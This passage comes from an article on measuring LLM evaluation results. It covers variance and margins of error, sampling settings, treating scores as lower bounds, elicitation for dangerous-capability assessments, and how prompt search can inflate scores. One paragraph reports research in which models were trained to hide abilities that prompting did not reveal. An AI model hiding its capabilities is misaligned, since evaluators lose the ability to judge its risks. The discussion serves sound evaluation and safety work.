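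Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates variation between answers to the same problem from variation due to the choice of problems. More answers per problem reduce only the variation between answers. With N problems and K answers to each, the uncertainty in the gap between two prompts is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{problems}} + V_{\text{answers}}/K}{N}}$$

where each V is a variance of the difference between the prompts. In the example with 200 disagreements, the margin of error is about 6.9 points either way. If four fifths of the variance comes from differences between answers, ten answers per problem would reduce the margin to about 3.6 points. The evaluator would then compare the average success rates for each problem, since McNemar's test requires a single pass or fail. Treating the ten answers as ten separate problems would be a mistake, because it would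 make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

For HumanEval, Wang estimates that two models scoring around 50 percent must differ by 11 points to reach p < 0.05 if the analysis ignores which problems each one solved. Pairing the results by problem lowers this to 8 points, and adding averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing should help in the same way when comparing two prompts for the same model.

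Always taking the most likely next token, as Ghoshal and colleagues did, removes most of the random variation, but the result then depends on a single path through each problem. This method can also distort the comparison with runs where reasoning is on. In *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference*, Qwen3.5-4B got stuck when reasoning this way and hit a 16,000-token cap on 16 of 20 problems. In 11 cases it was repeating one sentence. Each reasoning setting should therefore use the developer's recommended sampling method, with enough answers to average out the variation.

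### Which claim needs which condition?

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes, recommends always scoring every model the same way. Whether the prompts should also be the same depends on the purpose. An evaluator studying a particular prompt should hold it constant, while one studying what a model can do should look for conditions in which the model does well.

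In the 400-problem experiment, the code-only score with reasoning off applies to an editor that must insert code immediately. The code-only score with reasoning on applies to a product that passes the reply straight to another program but can wait for the model to reason. With a generous cap, the gap between the code-only and direct-prompting scores measures how much the code-only instruction lowers this model's score on problems of this kind. The equal-token results can help an evaluator choose between conditions at a given token budget, but they do not show the most the model can do.

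For that claim, a restricted score is only a lower bound. If E is the set of conditions tested and s(e) is the model's true success rate in condition e, then

$$\text{best achievable success rate} \geq \max_{e \in E} s(e)$$

If the tests are sound and the model didn't cheat, its successes show what it can do. Its failures are weaker evidence about its ability, because it may solve the same problems with a different prompt, as it did with direct prompting on 52 problems in the example.

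### When underestimating a model is dangerous

A safety assessment often needs evidence that a model cannot do something, such as carry out a serious cyberattack. A low score from a code-only prompt is poor evidence of this, because an attacker doesn't have to use the same prompt. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that better elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Its checklist includes setting a baseline, running a pilot, fixing glaring failures, and trying all promising prompting techniques, such as chain of thought.

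A model's score depends on its token budget as well as the prompt. The UK's AI Security Institute found that no model could complete one simulated cyberattack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. On software-engineering tasks, success rates rose by about 25 percent when the budget grew from one million to ten million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. These agents worked over many steps, and writing a single program takes far fewer tokens, but a low cap can make a capable model look weak on either kind of task.

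According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimise under-elicitation and match what potential misusers could do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also uses the effort of a motivated bad actor as its standard, but acknowledges that there is no clear stopping point because some further improvement is always possible.

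Even a thorough search over prompts may miss an ability that a model hides. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to hide abilities. On a code-generation task, prompting did not reveal the hidden ability, and only further training did. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends treating results as lower bounds and keeping a safety margin above them.

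### Does searching for better prompts inflate the score?

An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports the best result is partly rewarding luck. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), a study of how prompts affect text classifiers, the best of 36 prompts improved accuracy for the worst-served group by 1.9 points on one dataset, less than the gain of about 2.7 points expected from chance alone. The best prompt may also change when the test is repeated, especially if the test is small, as *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found. This can happen without bad faith. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) describes how developers can inflate a score by reporting the prompt that worked best during development.

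Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tested 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. When they chose the best prompt and reported its score on the same questions, the results were about 1 to 3 points above their reference on average. Part of that difference arises because the reference averages over the candidate prompts instead of choosing one.

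The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of problems and report its score on another. NAAIMES suggests using 2 to 5 problems for exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. With 400 problems, this split might leave about 100 for the final test, giving a margin of error of nearly 10 points for a model that solves 60 percent of them. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, so an evaluator choosing among a few prompts could tune on 100 problems and keep almost 300 for the final test, reducing the margin to under 6 points.

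Better prompts can raise scores even when they are optimised without access to the test questions. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared a fixed prompt without chain of thought with several alternatives, including automatically optimised prompts, on seven benchmarks, none of them about coding. The optimisers never saw the test questions, yet the best prompt for each model raised scores by 6 points on average. That figure is slightly too high because the best prompts were picked after seeing the test results. Simply asking for step-by-step reasoning, without any prompt search, raised the average score from 60.5 to 66.2 percent, nearly matching the 66.3 percent average of the two optimisers that the study ran on all seven benchmarks. The one reasoning model, o3-mini, gained less than the others.
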